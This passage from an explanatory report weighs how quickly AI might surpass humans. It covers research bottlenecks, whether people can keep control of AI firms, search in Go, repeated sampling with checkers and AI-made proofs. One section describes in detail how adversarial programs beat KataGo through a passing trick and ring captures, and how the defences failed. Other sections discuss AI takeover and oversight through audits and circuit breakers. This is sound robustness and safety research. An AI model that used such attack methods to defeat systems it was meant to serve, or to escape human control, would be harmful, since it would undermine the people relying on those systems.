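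*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another LessWrong post, adds that the argument would also imply that humans can't plan. Humans do plan, by relying on the parts of the world that are regular. AI's room to plan better therefore depends on how much regularity people have not yet found, and nobody has shown that little is left. Some chaotic systems can also be controlled. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings unpredictably when left alone, but a fast enough vibration will hold it upright.

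Speed also makes chaos less of a problem, because a system that checks and revises its plan every minute needs only short forecasts. Similarly, a player who could push the ball after every bounce would have to predict only one bounce at a time. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could follow an elaborate ten-year plan exactly, but a weaker reason to doubt that a fast system would win a contest that lasts a weekend.

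### How the bottlenecks might loosen

Trammell himself lists several ways in which AI researchers could have an advantage over human ones. They are easy to copy, quick to share what they learn, and presumably will not leave to found a competitor. Developers could eventually make them more varied than any human team, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. He expects a large one-time jump in the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together, after which the question would again be how fast that limit rises.

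Better research judgement could matter more than any of these, because it reduces the number of experiments that have to run one after another. *TasteVal* measures this directly by running experiments one at a time on a single chip, so a researcher who needs half the computing time also waits half as long for results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the earlier example, if the same factor shortened the ten-minute test for the copy that thinks 50 times faster, the copy would finish almost 13 times as fast as a person, instead of six times as fast.

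The efficiency of the best models on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. All the tasks also had quick feedback and clear scores, which many fields lack. With those reservations, *TasteVal* puts its efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance of an explosion driven by better research judgement alone rises from 51% to 88%.

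Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that could slow the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and for each one they name something that might counteract it.

| Bottleneck | What might counteract it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations, synthetic data, agents' own experience, methods that need less data |
| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
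| Neural networks of today's kind are not enough | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Research gets harder | Better hypotheses, fewer experiments, cheaper AI researchers |
| Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | More copies working in groups, learning by interaction |
| Nobody can test superhuman work well | AI-built tests, AI help for human judges |
| People slow AI down deliberately | Economic and political pressure, international competition |

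Many of the countermeasures rely on more or better AI, so they only work if AI gets good enough before the bottleneck slows progress. Genewein and colleagues accept this and treat the strength of each bottleneck as an open research question. They are most confident about research getting harder. By one estimate they cite, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with enough chips could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving the chips from other work. Trammell would reply that there may not be 20 times as much useful work for them to do.

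Genewein and colleagues separately list limits that superintelligence cannot escape, and they give no countermeasure for some of them. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, such as many in biology, take as long as the physical processes involved, and building things also takes time. AI systems doing research could choose such experiments better and run more of them in parallel, but they would still have to wait for cells to divide.

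Economic models give different results on how much the remaining slow steps matter. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, meaning in practice that it would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the opposite case, in which productivity rises quickly on automated tasks, but the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly and growth slows. In both models, *f* in Amdahl's law has to approach 1, and the outcome depends on how fast it does.

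### People have AI too

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields, but they say that today's humans are the wrong comparison. Unlike chess players, who have to play unaided, people in a real conflict would use every tool they have, including AI.

Barak and Edelman distinguish AI with short-term goals from AI with long-term goals. Short-term work produces something people can judge on its own merits, such as a program, a bridge design or a won game of chess. Long-term work means strategy for a company or a country, which nobody can judge with confidence until years later. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The firms' engineers are equally good, so the automated firm can pull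 far ahead only if its strategy is much better.

Barak and Edelman doubt that processing information better than humans would give AI systems a large advantage in strategy and leadership, partly because the world is too chaotic for very elaborate strategies. Their evidence includes scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, or about three standard deviations above average.

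The scores are weak evidence about AI. They reflect which people companies hire within the human range, not how a leader far outside that range would perform, and medical schools select for test results much more directly than company boards do. One reader of the essay also pointed out that an AI system needs to find only one strategy that beats humans, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Another thought they had the professions the wrong way round, because mathematicians may follow a programme for decades while many executives think about the next quarter.

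Barak and Edelman also expect people to keep control because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, even though it took thousands of years to discover. Similarly, an AI adviser could explain why selling a product at a loss would win market share, and a human could judge the explanation. Barak and Edelman think a sensible board would refuse to blindly trust an AI chief executive whose strategy was too complicated to explain.

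In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each do a limited task. One service develops new services, so the collection could become as capable as any general AI without a single agent in charge. An AI agent that tried to take over would then face people who could already use superhuman help with engineering, security and planning. But Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler for the less reassuring possibility that a market of AI services could develop into coordinated groups of agents that nobody had designed.

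Shared tools also make it harder to say what "ahead of humans" means, since people who use them do better too. In Genewein and colleagues' test, a system could beat the experts of 2010 and still do no better than those experts would with current AI. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI. In their view, humans are powerful because of their technology, not their biology, and AI adds to that technology. They accept that machines are faster, but think speed is irrelevant to most work. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

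To support this, they predict that trained people with simple software will do about as well as AI at forecasting events such as elections and at persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance limits what anyone can achieve. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, contains mixed evidence on persuasion. The widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised, but chatbots that flattered and agreed with users had harmed some of them, which had surprised most observers.

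### Why having the same tools may not be enough

People and AI systems can have the same tools but not use them equally well. A language model can take in several books in seconds and pass one program's output straight to the next, while a person has to read that output first. Suppose a thousand copies each write 20 words a second, the rate estimated earlier for an ordinary model. Together they would write 1.2 million words a minute, which would take 4,800 people to read at 250 words a minute each. A manager can ask another AI system for a summary, but then has to trust that system to mention whatever matters. Barak and Edelman's point about checking applies most where there is a good checker, such as a test suite, and least to judgements about strategy.

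The same difference affects whole organisations. Companies have layers of management partly because people can exchange only a limited amount of information. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. A human chief executive with excellent AI advisers could not, so the two firms in Barak and Edelman's example may differ in more than strategy.

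Competition could then push people out of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of a firm's work and people do the other 10%, which AI could do as fast as it does the rest. If AI is twice as fast as people, the mixed firm works 1.8 times as fast as an all-human one, and removing the people raises this only to 2. If AI is 100 times as fast, removing them raises it from about 9 to 100. The faster AI gets, the more speed the firm loses by keeping people, even if they are as good at their jobs as before. The calculation assumes that AI can do their part as well as they do, which is often the point in dispute.

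Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person has to approve every action, either the person ends up approving actions without checking them or the system loses to a less safe competitor. But they think people can stay in control without approving everything, through audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may access, and circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They also expect reckless companies to do worse in the market, and point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

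The example supports both sides, because Waymo succeeded both by being careful and by taking the driver out of the car. People still supervise the service, but not every driving decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and war is where a slow decision may do the most harm and where no regulator can stop the other side from using its systems.

### Questions of fact that divide the two sides

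The two sides disagree about how much important work would stay slow, and how quickly that share would shrink as AI improved. The answer surely differs between fields. A mathematician with a proof checker may wait seconds for a result, while a doctor testing a drug may wait years.

They also disagree about whether more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. With a fixed number of chips, adding researchers can raise output without limit if the elasticity is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1. At exactly one half, the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. Their estimate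 was above 1 in a basic model but below 1 in a second model that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

Researchers can more easily test how many copies can usefully work on one problem. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined task for a fixed time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently. Researchers could see when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools delay this. They could also examine past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if each was useful only because of earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

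Better planning is harder to measure, because nobody knows how much of the world is predictable or controllable in ways people have missed. Forecasting contests can test short-term predictions, but assessing a ten-year strategy takes ten years.

The argument from shared tools depends on whether people who use AI do as well as AI working alone, and on how much their involvement slows the work. Researchers can measure both by studying teams of humans and AI. Firms have a reason to keep people who add good judgement and little delay, but if people mostly add delay, competition will favour firms that leave them out.

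## What search added in Go and other board games

The effect of search alone is easiest to measure in board games, because researchers can switch the search off and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are almost 17 billion ways to place just the first four stones, so no program can check every line of play.

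DeepMind built four main versions of its Go program. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 online games it played against leading professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, the strongest of the four, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

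### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network to evaluate positions. The network gives each legal move a *prior probability*, which is roughly how promising the move looks before any search. It also gives the whole position a *value*, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The simplest way to use such a network would be to play the move with the highest prior. AlphaGo Zero uses *Monte Carlo tree search* instead, which explores possible continuations one at a time and keeps a record of how they turned out. ("Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. Earlier Go programs judged a position by playing fast, random games from it, but AlphaGo Zero relies on its network's value.) For every move it considers, the program stores the prior *P*, the number of visits *N* and the average value *Q* of the positions it has reached through that move. It then runs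 many *simulations*:

1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, where *U* is a bonus for moves it has explored little. It does the same for the opponent's reply, and so on, until it reaches a position that it hasn't examined before.
2. The network gives that position a value, and gives priors to the moves available there.
3. The program goes back along the path, adds one to each move's *N* and works the new value into each move's *Q*. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign of the value changes at every turn.

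When the simulations are over, the program plays the move it has visited most. The bonus is

*U* = *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

where *T* is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A high prior gives a move a large bonus at first, but the bonus shrinks with each visit, while the bonuses of neglected moves slowly grow.

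Suppose there are three legal moves, *c* is 1, and the program has run four simulations. Three went to move A, which the network rated highest. The first gave a value of +0.1, but the next two looked further ahead and gave −0.3 and −0.4, so the average for A is −0.2. The other simulation went to move B and gave −0.2.

| Move | Prior *P* | Visits *N* | Average value *Q* | Bonus *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
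| A | 0.6 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The fifth simulation therefore goes to C, and the network values the resulting position at +0.4. C's total rises to about 0.51, against 0.14 for A and B, so the sixth simulation also goes through C and reaches the opponent's reply. If the network values that position at +0.2, C's average falls to 0.3. If the average stays there, C gets the next six simulations too. After twelve simulations, A has three visits, B has one and C has eight. If the search stops here, the program plays C, even though the network gave it a prior of only 10%. If the search continues, the fourteenth simulation goes to A or B, because their bonuses have grown enough for one of their totals to overtake C's.

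C already had the best average after the fifth simulation, but that average came from a single evaluation, which could have been a fluke. A move gets many visits only if it still looks good after the program has examined the replies to it, so it is safer to choose the final move by visit count.

In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. These covered only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so the search would have been of little use without a network to guide it toward promising moves.

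### Ratings with and without search

*Elo ratings*, which come from chess, turn the results of games into a number for each player. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the first should win a share of their games equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four, and one rated 400 points above wins ten in eleven. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change these odds.

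Silver and colleagues held a tournament between the AlphaGo versions, with five seconds for each move. They also entered AlphaGo Zero's network without search, so it played the move with the highest prior probability.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

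The same network gained 2,130 rating points from five seconds of search. That gap implies that the network without search would win about one game in 210,000 against the version with search. Nobody played that many games, so the figure is an extrapolation, but the ratings were fairly accurate where Silver and colleagues could check them. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implies an 87% win rate, and it won 89 of 100 games in a match with much longer thinking times.

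Without search, the best network of 2017 would have won only about one game in 50 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. Better networks also mattered, and Silver and colleagues estimate that two changes to the network's design added about 600 Elo points each.

The strength of KataGo, an open-source program that learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, can be compared with human ratings. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo's best network at the time was about as strong as a weak professional without search, with a rating of 2,738. Eight simulations per move raised this to 3,063, which would put it among the world's top 500 players. With 512 simulations it reached about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player. These ratings are rough because they come from a chain of comparisons between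 programs. Still, they are a clear example of a system overtaking people through search alone, since the network did not change.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move is the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol. One commentator called it very strange and another thought it was a mistake. Lee needed nearly 15 minutes to answer it, and AlphaGo went on to win. David Silver, who led the project, looked up the program's calculations after the game. According to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), the program had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play the move.

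AlphaGo Lee, unlike AlphaGo Zero, had learned its priors from human games, so a prior measured how likely people were to play a move, not how good the move was. Its selection rule, nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's, gives very little help to a move that people rarely play. With *c* equal to 1, a move with a prior of one in ten thousand would have a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 simulations of other moves, and its first visit would halve that. The search would keep returning to it only if the positions that followed looked better than the alternatives. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* makes the same point, and adds that the search involved some random sampling, so the same program might not have played Move 37 again.

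With move 37, AlphaGo therefore did depart from the habits it had learned from people, but search was only part of the reason. The favourable evaluations came partly from a second network, which had learned to judge positions from games that AlphaGo played against itself. A low probability also does not make a move superhuman. Google reported after the match that Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game, which won him the game, also had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played.

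### How search trains the network

AlphaGo Zero uses search both to choose moves and to train its network. It plays against itself, searching at every move. Training then adjusts the network so that its priors move closer to the search's visit counts and its values move closer to the actual results of the games.

In the example above, the network's priors for A, B and C were 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search divided its visits 25%, 8% and 67%. Training would raise the network's prior for C and for similar moves in similar positions. The next search would start with C and could spend its simulations on what happens after it. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe each round as a small improvement that makes the next round's games better, which gives the network better material to learn from.

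A loop like this could get stuck if the network gave a good move such a low prior that the search never tried it. To prevent this, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any move but could still reject bad ones.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and was better than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. The version in the tournament trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years to play as many, so the speed at which it could play games mattered as well as search.

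Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49% for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

The loop makes it hard to separate what search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength from what the network contributed. Without search, the network was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which did search and ran on 176 graphics chips. Training on the results of millions of searches had enabled the network to pick moves immediately that AlphaGo Fan had to search for. The 2,130 points measure only what search adds during a game and leave out what it contributed during training.

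### Trading training for search in Hex

If training and search can each make a player stronger, a developer has to decide how to divide computation between them. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest model had one layer with a single artificial neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games.

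Ten times as much training computation could replace about fifteen times as much test-time compute, the computation used to choose each move during play. For example, a model that searches 480 positions per move would play about as well as one with ten times the training that searches 32. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. The better choice depends on how often the model will be used. Training happens once, but search uses more computation on every move, so extra search makes most sense for a few very important problems.

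Jones also found that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the time. He compares this to a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 100 numbers and the other draws 200, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins two thirds of the time. In general, a player with *k* times as much computation as its opponent wins *k*/(*k* + 1) of these games. Hex players may behave as if each had a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and the player with the best strategy won.

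In this toy model, only the ratio of the two sides' computation matters, so doubling both leaves the odds unchanged. Returns also diminish, since a side with ten times its opponent's computation wins 91% of games but needs 99 times as much to win 99%. In real Hex, the side with more computation did slightly better than the model predicts. Jones measured a gain of about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, so a side with twice as much would win 70% of games and one with ten times as much would win 95%.

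Jones considers the match with the toy model a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games. Go provides some support. Wang and colleagues estimate, partly by extrapolation, that an older KataGo network would gain about 834 points from increasing its simulations per move from 1,600 to 80,000. That is nearly 150 points per doubling, which again corresponds to a 70% chance of winning.

But larger models do not always play better. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero models of different sizes on four games and gave them all the same amount of search. Larger models were steadily better at Connect Four and Pentago. In checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, models improved up to a certain size and then got worse. Games of checkers and Oware tend to end in a small set of similar positions, so those positions appear very often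 in training. The largest models became better at judging these late positions and worse at judging the early positions where games are decided.

Skill at Hex on a small board also has a limit, because no player can beat perfect play, however much computation it uses. Jones's best models matched a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. But each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

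### A perfect simulator and a clear winner

Go suits search unusually well. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the knowledge they built into AlphaGo Zero. The rules give the program a perfect simulator, because it can compute exactly what the board will look like after any series of moves, even 50 moves ahead. They also give it a perfect checker, because they determine who won when a simulated game ends. Both are fast enough to use millions of times.

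Few real problems come with either. Suppose a company plans a product launch with a simulator that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time. The chance that it predicts all of the first 20 steps correctly is 36%. A deeper search would then mostly explore futures that won't happen. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver said that such results took a massive amount of computing power devoted to one task. He also said that if someone changed the rules of a game, a person would not need another 2,000 years to work out how to play it.

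Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its latest Gemini models, which work with language and images, use some of the techniques it pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero. How much search can help such models depends on whether their answers can be checked as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner.

### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Even in Go, a program can be far better than any human on average and still lose badly to a poor player who knows its weakness. Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo by training an attacking program that played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned only how to beat it. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

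The first attack tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but stopped working once KataGo used 32 simulations per move. This small amount of search was presumably enough because the bad result was only a move or two away.

After Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick, they found a weakness that was much harder to fix. In the new attack, KataGo builds a large ring of connected stones, and the attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker is otherwise a terrible player, and human amateurs beat it.

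KataGo's developer then began adding ring positions to its training, and researchers trained new attackers against the improved versions. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with later ones from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work.

| KataGo network | KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
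|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | None | 100% |
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |

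More search helps KataGo against any given attacker, but not nearly enough. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and KataGo still lost 72% of those games. The attacker was using 600 simulations per move. If Jones's toy model applied, a player with about 17,000 times as much search as its opponent would almost never lose. (The results for one million and ten million simulations come from only 50 games each, and the one for 100,000 from 40, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

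Search fails here because it relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges rings in general, even a million simulations will mostly repeat the mistake. Only a search deep enough to reach the capture can correct it.

These results also undermine Elo ratings, which are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, but the attacker beats KataGo. A rating describes how a player does against a normal range of opponents, and can be a very poor guide to how that player will do against an opponent who has studied their weaknesses.

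People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. But people had played against KataGo for years without finding the weakness before a program did.

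### Defences so far

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and new attacks beat all of them. One defence was training on ring positions, which KataGo's developer had introduced. It worked very well against the original attacker, but training the attacker further produced versions that used rings of a slightly different shape. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move, although it did worse when KataGo searched more.

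In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096. So the defence made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more.

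The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently. With enough search, the resulting program reached the level of top professionals, but it still lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 simulations. The weakness is therefore not limited to one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, the training method that made these programs so strong. A program that only plays copies of itself may never see a strategy that those copies don't use.

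None of the defended programs handled rings as reliably as a human does. Training against any one known attack took little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually solve the problem. But finding the attacks takes much more computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. They tested KataGo's networks only up to May 2024, so their results don't show how well a newer one would hold up.

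The attackers did have one big advantage: they could practice without limit against a copy of their opponent that never changed. An AI system would be harder to attack if its developer kept it private and updated it often, though secrecy gave little protection in Go. Human players who had learned the ring attack from KataGo's games also used it to beat FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent.

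## Search on problems whose answers can be checked

Search can also work outside board games if there is another way to tell right answers from wrong ones. How well it works depends on how often a single try succeeds and how often the check gives the wrong result.

### Five thousand tries and an imperfect checker

Many tries can make up for a low chance of success on each one, as they did in the OpenBSD search. If an AI system has a 0.001 chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in 5,000 tries is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99%. A person making one try a day would need almost 14 years to make 5,000. If the chance per try were ten times smaller, the system would need about ten times as many tries for the same chance of at least one success.

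A right answer is useful only if somebody can pick it out from the wrong ones. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also passes 1% of wrong ones. Of the 5,000 answers, about 5 are right and 4,995 are wrong, and about 50 of the wrong ones pass. Only one in eleven of the answers that pass is right. In general, if the checker passes a share *f* of wrong answers, the share of passing answers that are right is

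*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula, so with 50,000 tries, about 50 right answers and 500 wrong ones would pass, and picking one at random would be no safer than before. A better checker helps much more. If it passed only one wrong answer in 10,000, ten of every eleven passing answers would be right. Two checkers that each pass 1% of wrong answers would do as well together if their mistakes were independent.

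It also helps if the checker can test part of an answer. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the system gets each step right half the time. It will write a correct proof only about once in a million tries, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If it can check each step before going on, it needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in all. Real proofs are harder, because a step can be valid without helping to prove the result.

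### Repeated tries with the models of 2024

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 tries at each problem. One test used real software bugs, with test suites to check the repairs. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 16% of the bugs with one try. With 250 tries, it found a working repair for 56%. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one try.

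The results were very different without a checker. Brown and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, problems from mathematics competitions. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 83% to 98%. They then chose one answer per problem without using the answer key, taking either the most common answer or the one that a second model rated highest. Only about 41% of the chosen answers were right. For more than half of the problems, the model had produced a right answer that these methods did not select.

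Across a set of problems, each tenfold increase in tries often solved about the same number of extra problems. This is probably because ten times as many tries can solve problems whose *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is about ten times smaller. If a test has as many problems with *p* near 0.1% as near 1%, going from 100 tries to 1,000 will solve about as many new problems as going from 10 to 100.

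Test suites are imperfect checkers too. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, took programs that had passed the standard tests for short programming problems and ran stricter tests on them. Weaker models had written more of the programs that passed only the standard tests, so a weak model could not match a single try from a strong enough one, however many tries it had. Suppose the tests pass 10% of wrong programs. If a model writes a right program 5% of the time, only 34% of its programs that pass will be right, however many it writes. A model that is right half the time does better with one unchecked try. Stroebl and colleagues also found that when a wrong program did some harm, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if the tries were free.

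### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs

In *program search*, a language model writes programs and a checker scores their output. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this method on a problem related to the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are either all alike or all different. The largest collection containing no set has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians would like to know how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest collection known before FunSearch had 496.

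FunSearch did not look for a larger collection directly. It looked for a short function that gives each card a priority, by repeating five steps:

1. Propose: the system shows a language model two earlier functions, in order of score, and asks for a better one.
2. Run: a fixed program goes through the cards from highest priority to lowest, and adds each card that doesn't complete a set with two it has already chosen.
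3. Score: the function's score is the number of cards in the collection. A function that crashes or takes too long gets no score.
4. Keep: the system stores the function with its score.
5. Vary: the system picks two stored functions for the next round, usually good ones. It keeps several separate populations so that one early success doesn't crowd out all other approaches.

A run used around a million proposals. Most were useless, but one function produced a collection of 512 cards. The result is easy to confirm because, for any two cards, exactly one third card completes a set. A computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and check whether that third card is in the collection.

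*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which can change whole programs of several hundred lines. Because the system uses better language models, it needs thousands of proposals instead of a million. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

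Program search works best when the score can rise gradually. If one function produces 500 cards and another produces 490, the system can build on the first. A failed proof has no such score. The 512 cards also show only that a collection of that size exists. Proving that no larger one exists requires an argument that covers every possible collection, and the system can't produce one by running programs.

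### Lean and OpenAI's October release

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones, so a wrong proof passes only if the kernel has a bug. In the notation above, *f* is close to zero. Lean can also check each intermediate result as soon as somebody writes it. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so people have to read the statement to check that.

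Until 2026, translating a proof into Lean took so long that few recent results were available in it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job expected to take years.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model got results on roughly one in eleven. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and proved special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

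Results took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, far less than OpenAI's agent team had used on the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost as much as successes, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems. The higher cost per problem is roughly a month's pay for a mathematician at an American university.

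### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function adds up 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers *s* for which the sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that its other zeros all lie on the vertical line where the real part of *s* is 1/2.

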